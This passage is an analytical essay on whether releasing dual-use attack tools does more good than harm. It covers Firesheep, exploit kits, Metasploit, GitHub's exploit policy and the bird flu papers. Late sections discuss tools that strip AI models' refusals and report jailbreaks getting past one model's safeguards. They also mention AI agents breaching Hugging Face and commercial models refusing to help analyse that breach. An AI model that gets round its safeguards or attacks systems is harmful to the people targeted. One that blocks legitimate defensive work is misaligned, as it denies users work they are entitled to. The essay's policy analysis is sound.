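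In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox extension, at a security conference. It displayed the names and photos of people using vulnerable sites on the same network, and double-clicking a name opened that person's account. In *Firesheep* (2010), the announcement on his website, codebutler, he wrote that the problem had been "talked about to death" while popular sites kept failing their users. He wanted everyone to demand a more secure web. In a follow-up post, *Firesheep, a day later*, he wrote that true success would be "when Firesheep no longer works at all".

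The history supports his complaint. Ian Gallagher, the security consultant who presented Firesheep with him, traced papers and tools for the attack back to 2004, and a McAfee researcher told Krebs on Security (2010) that people had discussed it since at least 2003. Errata Security released a pair of tools for it in 2007, and others followed in 2008 and 2009, the last aimed specifically at Facebook. Gallagher wrote that very little changed after each release and that mostly "hackers and geeks" had used the tools. They are an unusually useful comparison because they exploited the same weakness as Firesheep and differed from it mainly in how much skill they required.

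People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in just over a day. We can't tell from that count how many of them entered a stranger's account, and Butler said that many used it to test their own security or that of consenting friends. But attacks had certainly become easier. A writer for Network Computing, in *Releasing Firesheep*, needed three minutes to download it, install it and take over his wife's session, and he called the release the wrong action taken with the right intention. A blogger at Webmaster Source, who lived in a rural area, complained that a year earlier he could be fairly sure nobody at the local McDonald's would know how to take over his Twitter account, and now "some kid" might. He had no figures, but the skill needed for the attack had given users some real protection, and Firesheep removed it before the websites had replaced it.

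In *Firesheep, a week later*, Butler answered that Facebook and Twitter had long known of the problem and had knowingly put their users' privacy last. He also rejected the idea that a tool turns innocent people into attackers. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't address the blogger's complaint, because Firesheep let people who already wanted to cause trouble do so without any skill.

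### Whether Firesheep caused the repair

The large sites did move to encryption, at very different speeds.

| Service | Step | Date | Time from Firesheep's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Encryption on by default | January 2010 | Nine months before |
| GitHub | All accounts protected | About October 2010 | About the same time |
| Facebook | Encryption offered as an option | January 2011 | Three months after |
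| Twitter | Encryption offered as an option | March 2011 | Nearly five months after |
| Twitter | On by default for everyone | February 2012 | Nearly 16 months after |
| Facebook | On by default for everyone | July 2013 | 33 months after |

Gmail was encrypting everything before Firesheep came out, which showed that doing so was practical for a very large service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also built HTTPS Everywhere, a browser extension that made some sites use encryption. Facebook responded to Firesheep by saying that it had been testing encrypted access and hoped to offer it as an option in the coming months. It had a second reason to hurry when it discovered that somebody was stealing passwords across Tunisia, and in early January 2011 it moved users there to encrypted connections.

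Firesheep therefore probably brought forward work that had already begun, at least at Facebook. Sites had not changed after the tools of 2007 to 2009, which suggests that publicity on Firesheep's scale mattered, but those tools also came out before Gmail had set its example. GitHub is the site most likely to have responded quickly. The security expert whom KQED interviewed in *Don't Get Hacked by Firesheep Over Open Wi-Fi* said older sites might take longer because their developers had spent years assuming that unencrypted connections were safe, and had built that assumption into the core of their software.

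Users could do little to protect themselves in the meantime. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) advised people on open wifi to stick to low-risk activities such as reading the news, unless they had a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a computer's traffic as far as another server. Without a VPN, they had "no protection" on sites that did not offer encryption. According to Gallagher, avoiding the vulnerable sites was not enough either, because a Facebook button on an unrelated page could also make the browser send the cookie.

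### When forcing a repair is worth the exposure

A delay of this kind can cancel the benefit of a faster repair. Suppose an easy tool multiplies the monthly harm from a weakness by k until the repair. The repair comes T months after the tool's release, and would have come after U months without it. If the monthly harm is otherwise steady, the tool reduces the total only when:

**k × T < U**

If Firesheep tripled the number of account takeovers, a figure invented for illustration, whether it helped Facebook users depends on which date counts as the repair. Users who turned on encryption as soon as it became available waited 3 months, so Firesheep helped them if the option would otherwise have taken more than 9 months to arrive. Users who never changed their settings waited 33 months, so Firesheep helped them only if Facebook would otherwise have taken more than 99 months, until early 2019,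 to turn on encryption by default. That is hard to believe, because Facebook was already testing encryption in 2010. Interest in Firesheep probably faded well before 2013, which would lower the 99-month threshold, but nobody measured how much the tool increased takeovers at any point.

Butler's argument works as well as it does because a handful of companies could repair the weakness for everyone. Once Facebook changed its default, hundreds of millions of people were protected without having to understand cookies or install anything. The companies also knew how to repair the weakness and had put it off largely for business reasons, so bad publicity could change their minds. With SATAN, T was different for every computer, and for many it was longer than the 20 months between the release and Farmer's survey. If nobody can repair a weakness, as may be true of open-weight models that people have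 already downloaded, an easy tool adds to the harm every month without bringing a repair closer.

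## Exploit kits and attack frameworks: whether packaging increased attacks

SATAN and Firesheep were single tools, so it is hard to separate their effects from everything else that changed at the time. Later collections contained many exploits, programs that each take advantage of a particular software flaw. This let researchers compare the flaws that had ready-made attacks with the far larger number that did not. Criminals rented collections called exploit kits to other criminals. Security testers published collections called frameworks, which anyone, including the people who defend networks, could download.

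### Blackhole, a kit for rent

A developer known as Paunch wrote Blackhole, one of the most widely used exploit kits. His customers supplied their own malicious software and directed people to an infected web page. Blackhole did the part that took the most skill, getting the software onto each visitor's computer. According to KrebsOnSecurity, a licence cost $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year. Customers who did not want to run the kit themselves could rent a hosted version for $200 a week or $500 a month.

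KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that Paunch worked with several other criminals to buy new flaws and exploits, and that he also ran a more exclusive kit called Cool, which cost $10,000 a month. A French researcher known as Kafeine noticed that Cool's exploits turned up in Blackhole once their use in Cool became public. Cool's customers were therefore paying for earlier access to exploits. For another $50 a month, Paunch offered Blackhole's customers a service that disguised their malware from antivirus programs.

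Most Blackhole customers used the kit to spread Zeus and Citadel, programs that steal from bank accounts, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *'Blackhole' Exploit Kit Author Gets 7 Years* (2016). These customers had a way to make money from an infected computer, and Blackhole spared them from having to break into it themselves. The security company RSA linked Blackhole to between 75% and 80% of all web threats over two years, according to *Hackers move to create next Blackhole after 'Paunch' arrest*. That figure measures the kit's popularity better than its effect on the number of attacks, because some customers would surely have rented another kit if Blackhole had not existed. But most other kits cost thousands of dollars, so Blackhole probably attracted some people who could not have afforded one.

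The Russian authorities arrested Paunch in October 2013. Kafeine told Threatpost that part of the kit had gone almost four days without an update, which matters because software makers keep fixing the flaws a kit relies on. The arrest showed that anyone who rents a kit depends on a supplier the police can find. Lemos (2013) reported in *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* that experts still expected little real impact on the criminal market. This was only a prediction, but it is plausible because the arrest removed one supplier and left the demand in place.

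### Metasploit and other testing tools

Metasploit is probably the best-known of the open frameworks. The security researcher H. D. Moore started it in 2003, and the company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. Contributors write exploits in a common format, so a tester or an intruder who has learned to use one can easily use the rest.

Litvak (2020), in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, divided attack tools into closed products (such as Cobalt Strike, which its makers sell to professional testers), open tools that work as they are (such as Metasploit), and open libraries that a programmer has to build into something else.

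Litvak, who worked at the security company Intezer, published a map of who used the open tools later that month in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020). He compiled data on 129 tools and searched malware samples and security reports for signs of them, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). The users ranged from low-level gangs to elite financial criminals and groups working for governments. Litvak explained that unsophisticated groups adopt these tools because they lack the resources to build their own.

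The map is good evidence that attackers of every kind use published tools. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how many attacks would have failed without them. A government agency that used a free program might have written its own instead, while a small gang is less likely to have been able to.

Some evidence suggests that ease of use matters. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, researchers looking for servers that intruders use to control infected computers found Cobalt Strike on 1,441 and Metasploit on 1,122, together about a quarter of all the servers found. The researchers attributed the tools' popularity to their graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which help even relatively inexperienced attackers. Some of the servers may have belonged to legitimate testers, so the figures may overstate use by attackers.

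Cobalt Strike had more servers than Metasploit in these counts, even though it is a commercial product. Attackers sometimes steal software licences or crack trial versions, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Selling the tool only to professionals evidently did not keep it away from criminals. It may have stopped or delayed some of them, but the server counts don't measure this.

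### What an odds ratio can show

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci of the University of Trento tried to measure how closely exploits and attacks are related. For *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) they took the US government's database of 49,599 known software flaws and compared it with three shorter lists:

- 8,122 flaws with proof-of-concept code in Exploit-DB, a public archive
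- 114 flaws that criminals had included in more than 90 exploit kits
- 1,277 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to the antivirus company Symantec

The percentages in this table are theirs, and the odds and odds ratios follow from them. The odds are the share of flaws with a recorded attack divided by the share without one. The odds ratio divides each group's odds by the odds for flaws in neither a kit nor the archive.

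| Flaws | Attack recorded | No attack recorded | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a criminal exploit kit | 75.73% | 24.27% | 3.12 | About 145 |
| With public code, but not in a kit | 4.08% | 95.92% | 0.043 | About 2 |
| Neither | 2.10% | 97.90% | 0.021 | 1 |

The odds of an attack were about twice as high for flaws with public code as for flaws that had no public code and weren't in a kit. With this many flaws, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. An administrator who has time to repair only some flaws therefore has a reason to start with those that have public code, whether the code caused the attacks or merely accompanied them.

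The ratio doesn't measure this, though it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to publish code. The ratio also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because Symantec's list counts a flaw once whether attackers used it against one computer or a million. It can also make the danger sound greater than it was, since about 96% of the flaws in the second row had no recorded attack. Even if public code caused the whole difference between 2.10% and 4.08%, it would account for only about 160 of the 1,277 attacked flaws.

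The ratio of 145 for exploit kits is even less informative about cause. Kit authors made money by choosing flaws that worked against many computers, and other criminals may have been exploiting some of those flaws already. Allodi and Massacci drew one firm conclusion from the overlap, that kit buyers got something that might work. Sellers of stolen credit card numbers, by contrast, often cheated their customers.

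Putting the kits in a separate row may also hide part of the effect of public code. The study's counts imply that roughly 65 of the attacked flaws had public code and were also in a kit. If kit authors copied that code, publication contributed to both rows. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites a 2018 case in which the RIG exploit kit adopted an attack on Internet Explorer after someone published proof-of-concept code. Attackers knew about the flaw before Microsoft had repaired it, so the code did not start the attacks, but it probably made them available to RIG's customers.

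### Why public code and attacks go together

The main difficulty is that people often publish code for flaws that attackers already favour. A flaw in a program that millions of people use attracts thieves, researchers who want recognition, and testers whose clients all run the program. Researchers also write code for a flaw because they have heard that someone is exploiting it. In either case, attackers would exploit flaws with public code more often even if they never read the code.

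Allodi and Massacci tried to reduce this problem with a case-control study, the method researchers used to link smoking to lung cancer, with attacked flaws in place of patients. For comparison, they drew 400 random samples from each list, choosing flaws that allowed similar kinds of damage to the attacked ones. In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 9.6% of the flaws with public code and 4.2% of those from the national database. Before matching, the figures were 4.8% and 2.6%, so differences in damage do not explain the association.

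One reason is that Exploit-DB covered many fairly minor flaws. Only 18% of the flaws with public code let an attacker read and alter everything on a system, compared with 52% of the attacked flaws and 75% of those in kits. Researchers mostly published code for flaws that were easy to exploit, while kit authors were willing to work harder for a bigger reward. By this measure, the flaws with public code were less attractive to attackers, which would make the code's effect look smaller than it was.

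Other differences probably bias the figure in the opposite direction. Symantec recorded attacks on its customers' computers, so it was more likely to notice attacks on popular programs. Its engineers may also have recognised attacks more easily when they had public code to study. The database also missed most attacks aimed at a single organisation. Because these biases run in both directions, the true effect of publishing code could be well below or above the crude figure.

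The same problem affects the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which many companies use to decide what to repair first. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. It used 16 variables and fit in a spreadsheet. By 2022 the system used more than 1,000 variables, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Current scores cover the next 30 days. Empirical Security announced that version 5, released on 15 June 2026, is a 23% improvement on the previous version.

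Publicly available exploit code is one of the system's inputs, along with a flaw's age, the software's maker and mentions of the flaw online. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the newest version gives exploit code because FIRST, the organisation behind the system, does not share the underlying data, model or source code, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) pointed out. Knowing the weight would not settle whether publishing exploit code increases attacks. A model can predict attacks well from public code simply because researchers are good at spotting which flaws attackers will want.

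### Earlier disclosure and earlier attacks

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra had data on when attacks happened, which makes causation a little easier to judge. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies, covering 2006 and 2007, to compare flaws disclosed publicly right away with flaws first reported privately.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that immediate disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more companies, but did not change the total number of attacks. An earlier version, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slight fall in the total. Since the two versions differ a little, the safest conclusion is that any effect on volume was small.

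The attacks were more intense but also ended sooner, so the total stayed about the same. In a post for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggested that companies had put defences in place earlier, so attackers moved on to other flaws. In terms of the inequality for Firesheep, k × T < U, the two sides were roughly equal.

Even with an equal total, immediate disclosure may have helped companies that could respond quickly and harmed slower ones. Ransbotham and Mitra warned that weaker and poorer groups may bear more of the harm. The effect was stronger in periods when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. Ransbotham and Mitra did not think their results proved that private reporting was better.

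*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) suggests that who gets the information first does matter. It examined 13,249 flaws, of which 345 had come through companies that pay researchers for their discoveries. Attackers were just as likely to eventually exploit those 345 as the others, but they took longer to start, and the flaws produced fewer alerts. Some of the difference could be due to the flaws rather than the way they were disclosed, because the companies may have bought unusual ones.

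Both studies compare ways of announcing a flaw rather than a description with a working tool, so they are only indirect evidence about packaging. They also cover only flaws that defenders could do something about.

### Shorter delays in 2025 and 2026

Defenders now have much less time than they did in 2006. The security company VulnCheck identified 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025 (*State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). Rapid7 (2026) counted new and serious flaws with confirmed attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports Rapid7's figures on how long flaws took to reach the US government's list of exploited flaws.

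| Company | Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 23.6% | 28.96% |
| Rapid7 | New, serious flaws with confirmed attacks | 71 | 146 |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to the government's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7 | Mean time from publication to the government's list | 61 days | 28.5 days |

The incident response company Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at minus 7 days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). This means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch or announcement. A few very early attacks can pull the average below zero even if most begin after the patch or announcement.

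All these figures exclude unexploited flaws, and they depend heavily on which list of exploited flaws is used. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days for a flaw to reach such a list, compared with 5 days in Rapid7's figures. VulnCheck probably includes more old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting. The same report describes new guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

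For about 256 of VulnCheck's 884 flaws, attacks began no later than the official announcement. Code published afterwards can't have started those attacks, although it may have let people carry them out who couldn't before. For the rest, the delay between announcement and attack is now so short that withholding code may give defenders only a few extra days, especially if attackers can have AI write the exploit. But the fewest systems are patched during those days, so a tool released then has the most targets. The shrinking delay supports installing patches quickly more than it supports either side in the dispute over publishing code.

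### The dispute over unrestricted release

Security professionals argued about this at length in 2019, largely because of a blog post by Andrew Thompson of Mandiant. According to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a critical reply, he saw "no viable justification" for releasing what the profession calls offensive security tools on the open internet. In a passage quoted in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Thompson accepted that the tools help testers improve security and objected only to giving them to everybody.

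His side mainly argues that free tools save attackers the time and money they would otherwise spend developing their own. Litvak described critics who see every free release as a missed chance to make attackers bear that expense. It shifts instead to defenders, who have to learn to recognise the new tool and protect their systems from it, usually without having asked for it. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), which lists arguments for and against, adds that attackers can plausibly deny using free tools and can discard them with little loss. When many groups use the same program, finding it on a computer does little to identify the intruder.

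Many testers replied that defenders don't take a weakness seriously until somebody exploits it in front of them, as AirSnort's users argued in 2001. This is often true, but it shows only that testers need tools. A hired tester could give the same demonstration with a program that only testers had.

The argument about detection is stronger. Defenders can take a public tool apart, learn what traces it leaves and check whether their alarms detect it. Amit Serper, a security researcher, said that if government-backed groups stopped using a well-known public tool, they would create "something unknown for themselves", which defenders would have to find without having seen it before. This is a good argument about such groups, which can afford to write their own software. It is much weaker for the gangs Litvak described, which adopt public tools because they can't afford to write their own.

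Training is also difficult to provide through restricted access. People without money or an employer in the industry can teach themselves with free tools, then prove their ability by publishing their own. Vetting applicants would probably favour those who already had jobs and credentials. Critics can fairly answer that students need some tools to practise with, but not necessarily the newest attack on unpatched systems.

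In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) focused on attackers who could not exploit a flaw without the tool. None of the studies measured how many such attackers there were. Litvak's map covers groups that used the tools, and the odds ratio is about flaws, so neither identifies attackers who would have failed without the tools.

Another problem is that a voluntary norm would mainly restrain people who were already cautious, because most people who release attack code believe that sharing it is right. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* also raises this problem. A website that hosts the code, however, can enforce a rule on people who disagree with it, as GitHub did in 2021 when it removed an exploit for the ProxyLogon flaws in Microsoft's email server.

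## The ProxyLogon exploit and GitHub's rule on dual-use code

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its widely used email server software. Researchers called the flaws ProxyLogon. Hafnium, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had been exploiting them since January, and at least ten such groups were soon doing the same, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Estimates of the number of servers broken into ranged from 100,000 to several hundred thousand.

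On 10 March, Nguyen Jang, an independent security researcher, used GitHub to publish a proof of concept that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours. According to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*, a spokesperson explained that the code was for "a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited."

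Jang told Vice that he didn't mind the removal. He had also written an explanation in Vietnamese on Medium, a blogging site, because he wanted to give everyone a last chance to patch. Dark Reading called his code the first fully functional public exploit for the flaws, but Jang said it needed some tweaks. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) reported that he told another outlet it would crash with many errors, "Just for trolling the reader". Three other researchers said it worked after some adjustments. It was therefore closer to research code than to a packaged tool, and most useful to someone who could repair an exploit but not write one.

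### The case for removing the code, and the case against

An estimated 125,000 servers were still unpatched the day before Jang published. Some belonged to small organisations, which often lack the staff or money to patch quickly, as analysts pointed out in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. The best-known attackers so far were skilled and state-backed, and analysts feared that ordinary criminals would follow. A nearly working exploit would have helped those criminals most, so even a delay of a week or two might have spared some servers. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary urged researchers to keep such code private and publish defensive advice based on it.

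Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, argued that exploit code can give organisations the incentive they need to install patches. By 10 March, though, Microsoft had been urging customers to patch for a week, and administrators who had ignored those warnings were unlikely to respond to exploit code on GitHub.

Another critic, the security company Tenable, argued in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that attackers would keep sharing the exploit in underground forums while defenders lost the copy they needed to study. But the code was still available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). Both defenders and intruders could download it there, which weakens the case for removal as much as it weakens Tenable's objection. The removal probably made little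 difference to anyone willing to search for a copy, and nobody seems to have measured whether it slowed down anyone else.

Much of the anger was about Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Dave Kennedy, the founder of the security company TrustedSec, said the removal left him speechless and considered leaving GitHub, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Yanks Exchange Server Exploit Proof Of Concept Code From GitHub*. Critics suspected that GitHub had removed the exploit only because it targeted a Microsoft product. Others replied that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' software, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates*. Even if they were right, GitHub had no clear rule explaining why it removed this exploit and left so many others up.

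### How GitHub rewrote its rule

GitHub's rule at the time banned anything that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". Read literally, this would have excluded Metasploit. On 29 April GitHub proposed narrowing the ban to malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm", and invited comments. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021), GitHub's chief security officer, wrote that the aim was to separate "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research.

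Most commenters disliked the draft. Robert Graham of Errata Security pointed out that attackers had already automated the downloading of his code, so he would technically be breaking the new rule. In the public discussion, which vollmera (2021) opened on GitHub's behalf, one commenter said that mimikatz, a tool for extracting passwords from Windows computers, had been instrumental in fixing how Windows handles passwords. The same commenter said that basically every attacker used it. A ban on whatever supports active attacks would therefore exclude some of the tools that defenders value most.

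One participant said that the value of a takedown depends on how easily attackers can add the exploit to their existing toolkits. A contributor to GitHub's policies replied that takedowns tend to push exploits into less public places, where defenders are less likely to see them. The final rule does not distinguish between exploits by how easy they are to use.

Hanley told the critics that GitHub did not want to judge the intentions behind dual-use projects. GitHub revised the draft twice in May and adopted it in early June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (GitHub, 2021) listed the main changes, including explicit permission for dual-use security research and a right of appeal. The final policy recommended, but did not require, that projects give a contact for complaints. Some researchers had feared that requiring one would expose people who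 publish anonymously to lawsuits.

### What the current policy permits

The rule's key wording was the same in July 2026. GitHub allows content used for research into vulnerabilities, malware or exploits because it believes that publishing this content benefits the security community. It also assumes that the people behind such projects mean well, whether they publish a written analysis or a finished attack program.

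GitHub's ban covers only direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms". Such support includes using GitHub to deliver malicious programs or control infected computers. The ban does not cover content that had a dual-use purpose before the abuse began.

GitHub makes an exception in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when it may restrict a dual-use project to interrupt an attack that is using GitHub to distribute the harmful code. It usually does this by requiring people to log in. Since accounts are free, a login is better at stopping malware that fetches code automatically than at stopping a person who wants a copy. GitHub removes content only as a last resort, when it can't put the content behind a login, as with a gist (a quick way of posting a short piece of code). Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub doesn't use them to purge every copy from the site.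 The owner can appeal.

Jang's exploit was a gist, so GitHub could still have removed it under this exception, but only if attackers had been using GitHub to distribute it. None of the reports suggested that they were. The Hacker News read the new policy as protecting exploits unless an active campaign directly incorporates them. The reason GitHub gave in March, that attackers were exploiting a recent flaw, would no longer be enough to justify removal.

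The policy ends with a sentence about npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, which GitHub considers a place for installing and running code, "and not for research." The policy doesn't spell out the consequences, but GitHub could presumably allow an exploit as a project and reject it as an npm package. That would be reasonable, because someone who visits a project page can read the explanation and any warnings first, while a registry often delivers code automatically to people who never look at it.

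This is as close as GitHub comes to holding a tool to a stricter standard than a paper, and it depends on where the author offers the program rather than on how easy it is to use. It would rarely affect removal tools, because they are usually Python programs and GitHub doesn't run PyPI, the main Python registry.

### Applying rules for exploits to removal tools

In May 2026, GitHub relied on the policy's sentence about educational value to defend hosting Heretic, as Akerman noted. This defense is reasonable up to a point, because a removal tool demonstrates a weakness and researchers can use it to study how refusals work. But the policy defines technical harms as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss, and a story describing child abuse causes none of these.

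An altered model might write an exploit that later brings down a hospital's computers, which would be a technical harm. But somebody would have to alter the model, get the exploit from it and carry out the attack, and GitHub would have supplied only the tool for the first step. The exception for widespread abuse wouldn't cover this case either, because it applies when an attack uses GitHub to distribute code, and a person who already has an altered model no longer needs GitHub.

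This gap matters more as open-weight models get better at attacking computers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A removal tool therefore adds less danger to this model than to one that refuses reliably.

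Defenders can use the same abilities. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). This supports giving defenders models that refuse less often, although Hugging Face apparently got what it needed without a removal tool.

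Temporary restriction also makes less sense for removal tools. Withholding the Exchange exploit for a few weeks would have given administrators time to install a patch. There is no patch to wait for with a removal tool, so a temporary limit would only postpone the harm.

Another GitHub rule fits better because it concerns what AI models produce. It bans projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, using AI to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including its marketing, its documentation and the help its maintainers give users. A removal tool whose instructions suggested making extremist propaganda would clearly break this rule.

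A general-purpose removal tool probably wouldn't break GitHub's rule on synthetic and manipulated media tools. GitHub promised to distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate dual or general use when it proposed the rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024). The wording is still broad enough that one user, in the discussion of GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, asked whether it would ban Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and the many programs built around it. The rule doesn't cover weapons or malware, so a removal tool that its author advertised for those purposes might instead break the general ban on content that promotes unlawful activities.

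GitHub bans some programs for what they do. Its general rules, under intellectual property, prohibit software that generates unauthorised licence keys, with no exception for research. GitHub could easily add tools that remove AI safeguards, but it hasn't because it believes that hosting dual-use code does more good than harm. That belief is based on experience with software exploits, which often lead to fixes.

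### Hosting altered models in 2026

GitHub doesn't appear to have tightened its rules for removal tools in 2026, and Heretic was still on the site in November. No package registry seems to have acted against such tools either. Hugging Face did take down at least one altered model, apparently without changing its written policy, which is dated April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists no changes up to October 2026.

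Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* shows. Many ordinary coding models can write malicious code, so the rule only makes sense if it depends on a model's purpose, which removing the model's refusals doesn't establish. Hugging Face can also restrict models outside its listed categories case by case, ConductAtlas notes, but the clause allowing this gives no criteria.

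In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person was still available to users who accepted certain conditions. Other people's models also remained, including one described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one model.

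It may have been going by the name, but not consistently, given which models stayed up. An uploader could also easily evade such a rule by giving the same model a duller name. The rule might still help by making the model harder for inexperienced criminals to find.

One clause in Hugging Face's policy could reach much further, though it seems to apply only to users in Australia. It requires people to take appropriate steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Anyone who uploads a model after removing all its refusals would struggle to show that they had done this.

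Hugging Face's record on sexual images suggests that a stricter written rule might not change much by itself. The company already bans sexual images that show real people without their consent, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence that only 3% of the hosted apps it audited moderated their output. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when a reporter sent the company a list of models that made such images, it removed only some of them.

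Enforcement may also become more contentious now that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. Nvidia publishes its own open-weight models, including the Nemotron model that Alice altered. If Hugging Face removed altered versions of Nemotron but kept altered versions of competitors' models, it would be suspected of favoring its owner, as GitHub was over the Exchange exploit.

A ban by one host may send people to another. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. A removal tool would be even easier to move, because almost any website could host such a small program. The largest altered models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and few sites will store and distribute files that large for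 free, so hosts have more control over those models than over the tools that produce them.

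## The bird flu papers and rules on publishing dual-use biology

Few people in the disputes over software wanted to suppress the written explanation of a flaw, but biologists have had to consider suppressing parts of papers. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish two papers on bird flu without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, called the request unprecedented.

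The papers concerned H5N1, a strain that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Nearly all the patients had caught it from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could spread easily between people. Two US-funded research groups produced altered forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison led one group, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led the other.

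### The request to withhold the methods

The government was following the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that its members all agreed that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risks of full publication. They also worried, though less, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. Kenneth Berns, a microbiologist on the board, found the risk of misuse more frightening than in any case the board had previously considered, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

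The board wanted the journals to publish the main conclusion, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so that governments would take the threat seriously. Scientists and health officials who needed the methods would get them privately. This resembled the limited disclosure that CERT/CC describes for software, except that nobody was preparing a patch that would end the need for secrecy.

Fouchier objected that the people monitoring flu in affected countries needed the details. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as arguing that if they found the same changes in wild viruses, they should "act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks". Gottron and Shea noted that other experts doubted surveillance was good enough for this and feared that a search for particular changes would miss others that were just as dangerous. Even so,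 Fouchier had found a weakness in the compromise, because a health ministry might want some of the same details that would be useful to an attacker.

### Why sharing with vetted recipients failed

The government promised a secure system through which legitimate scientists and health officials around the world could read the full papers, but it did not exist yet. The editors of both journals put off deciding about the cuts until they knew how it would work. Someone would have to decide who counted as legitimate in many countries, check the applicants and keep the details from spreading further. Berns later explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and "no agency was willing to take it on".

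Export controls were another obstacle. They restrict sending equipment or information abroad if it has uses in weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while the researchers share their results freely, as Alice Gast, the president of Lehigh University, explained in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). Researchers who agree to limit access for any reason lose the exemption. An author could therefore publish a method worldwide without a licence, but need one to send it to a single colleague abroad.

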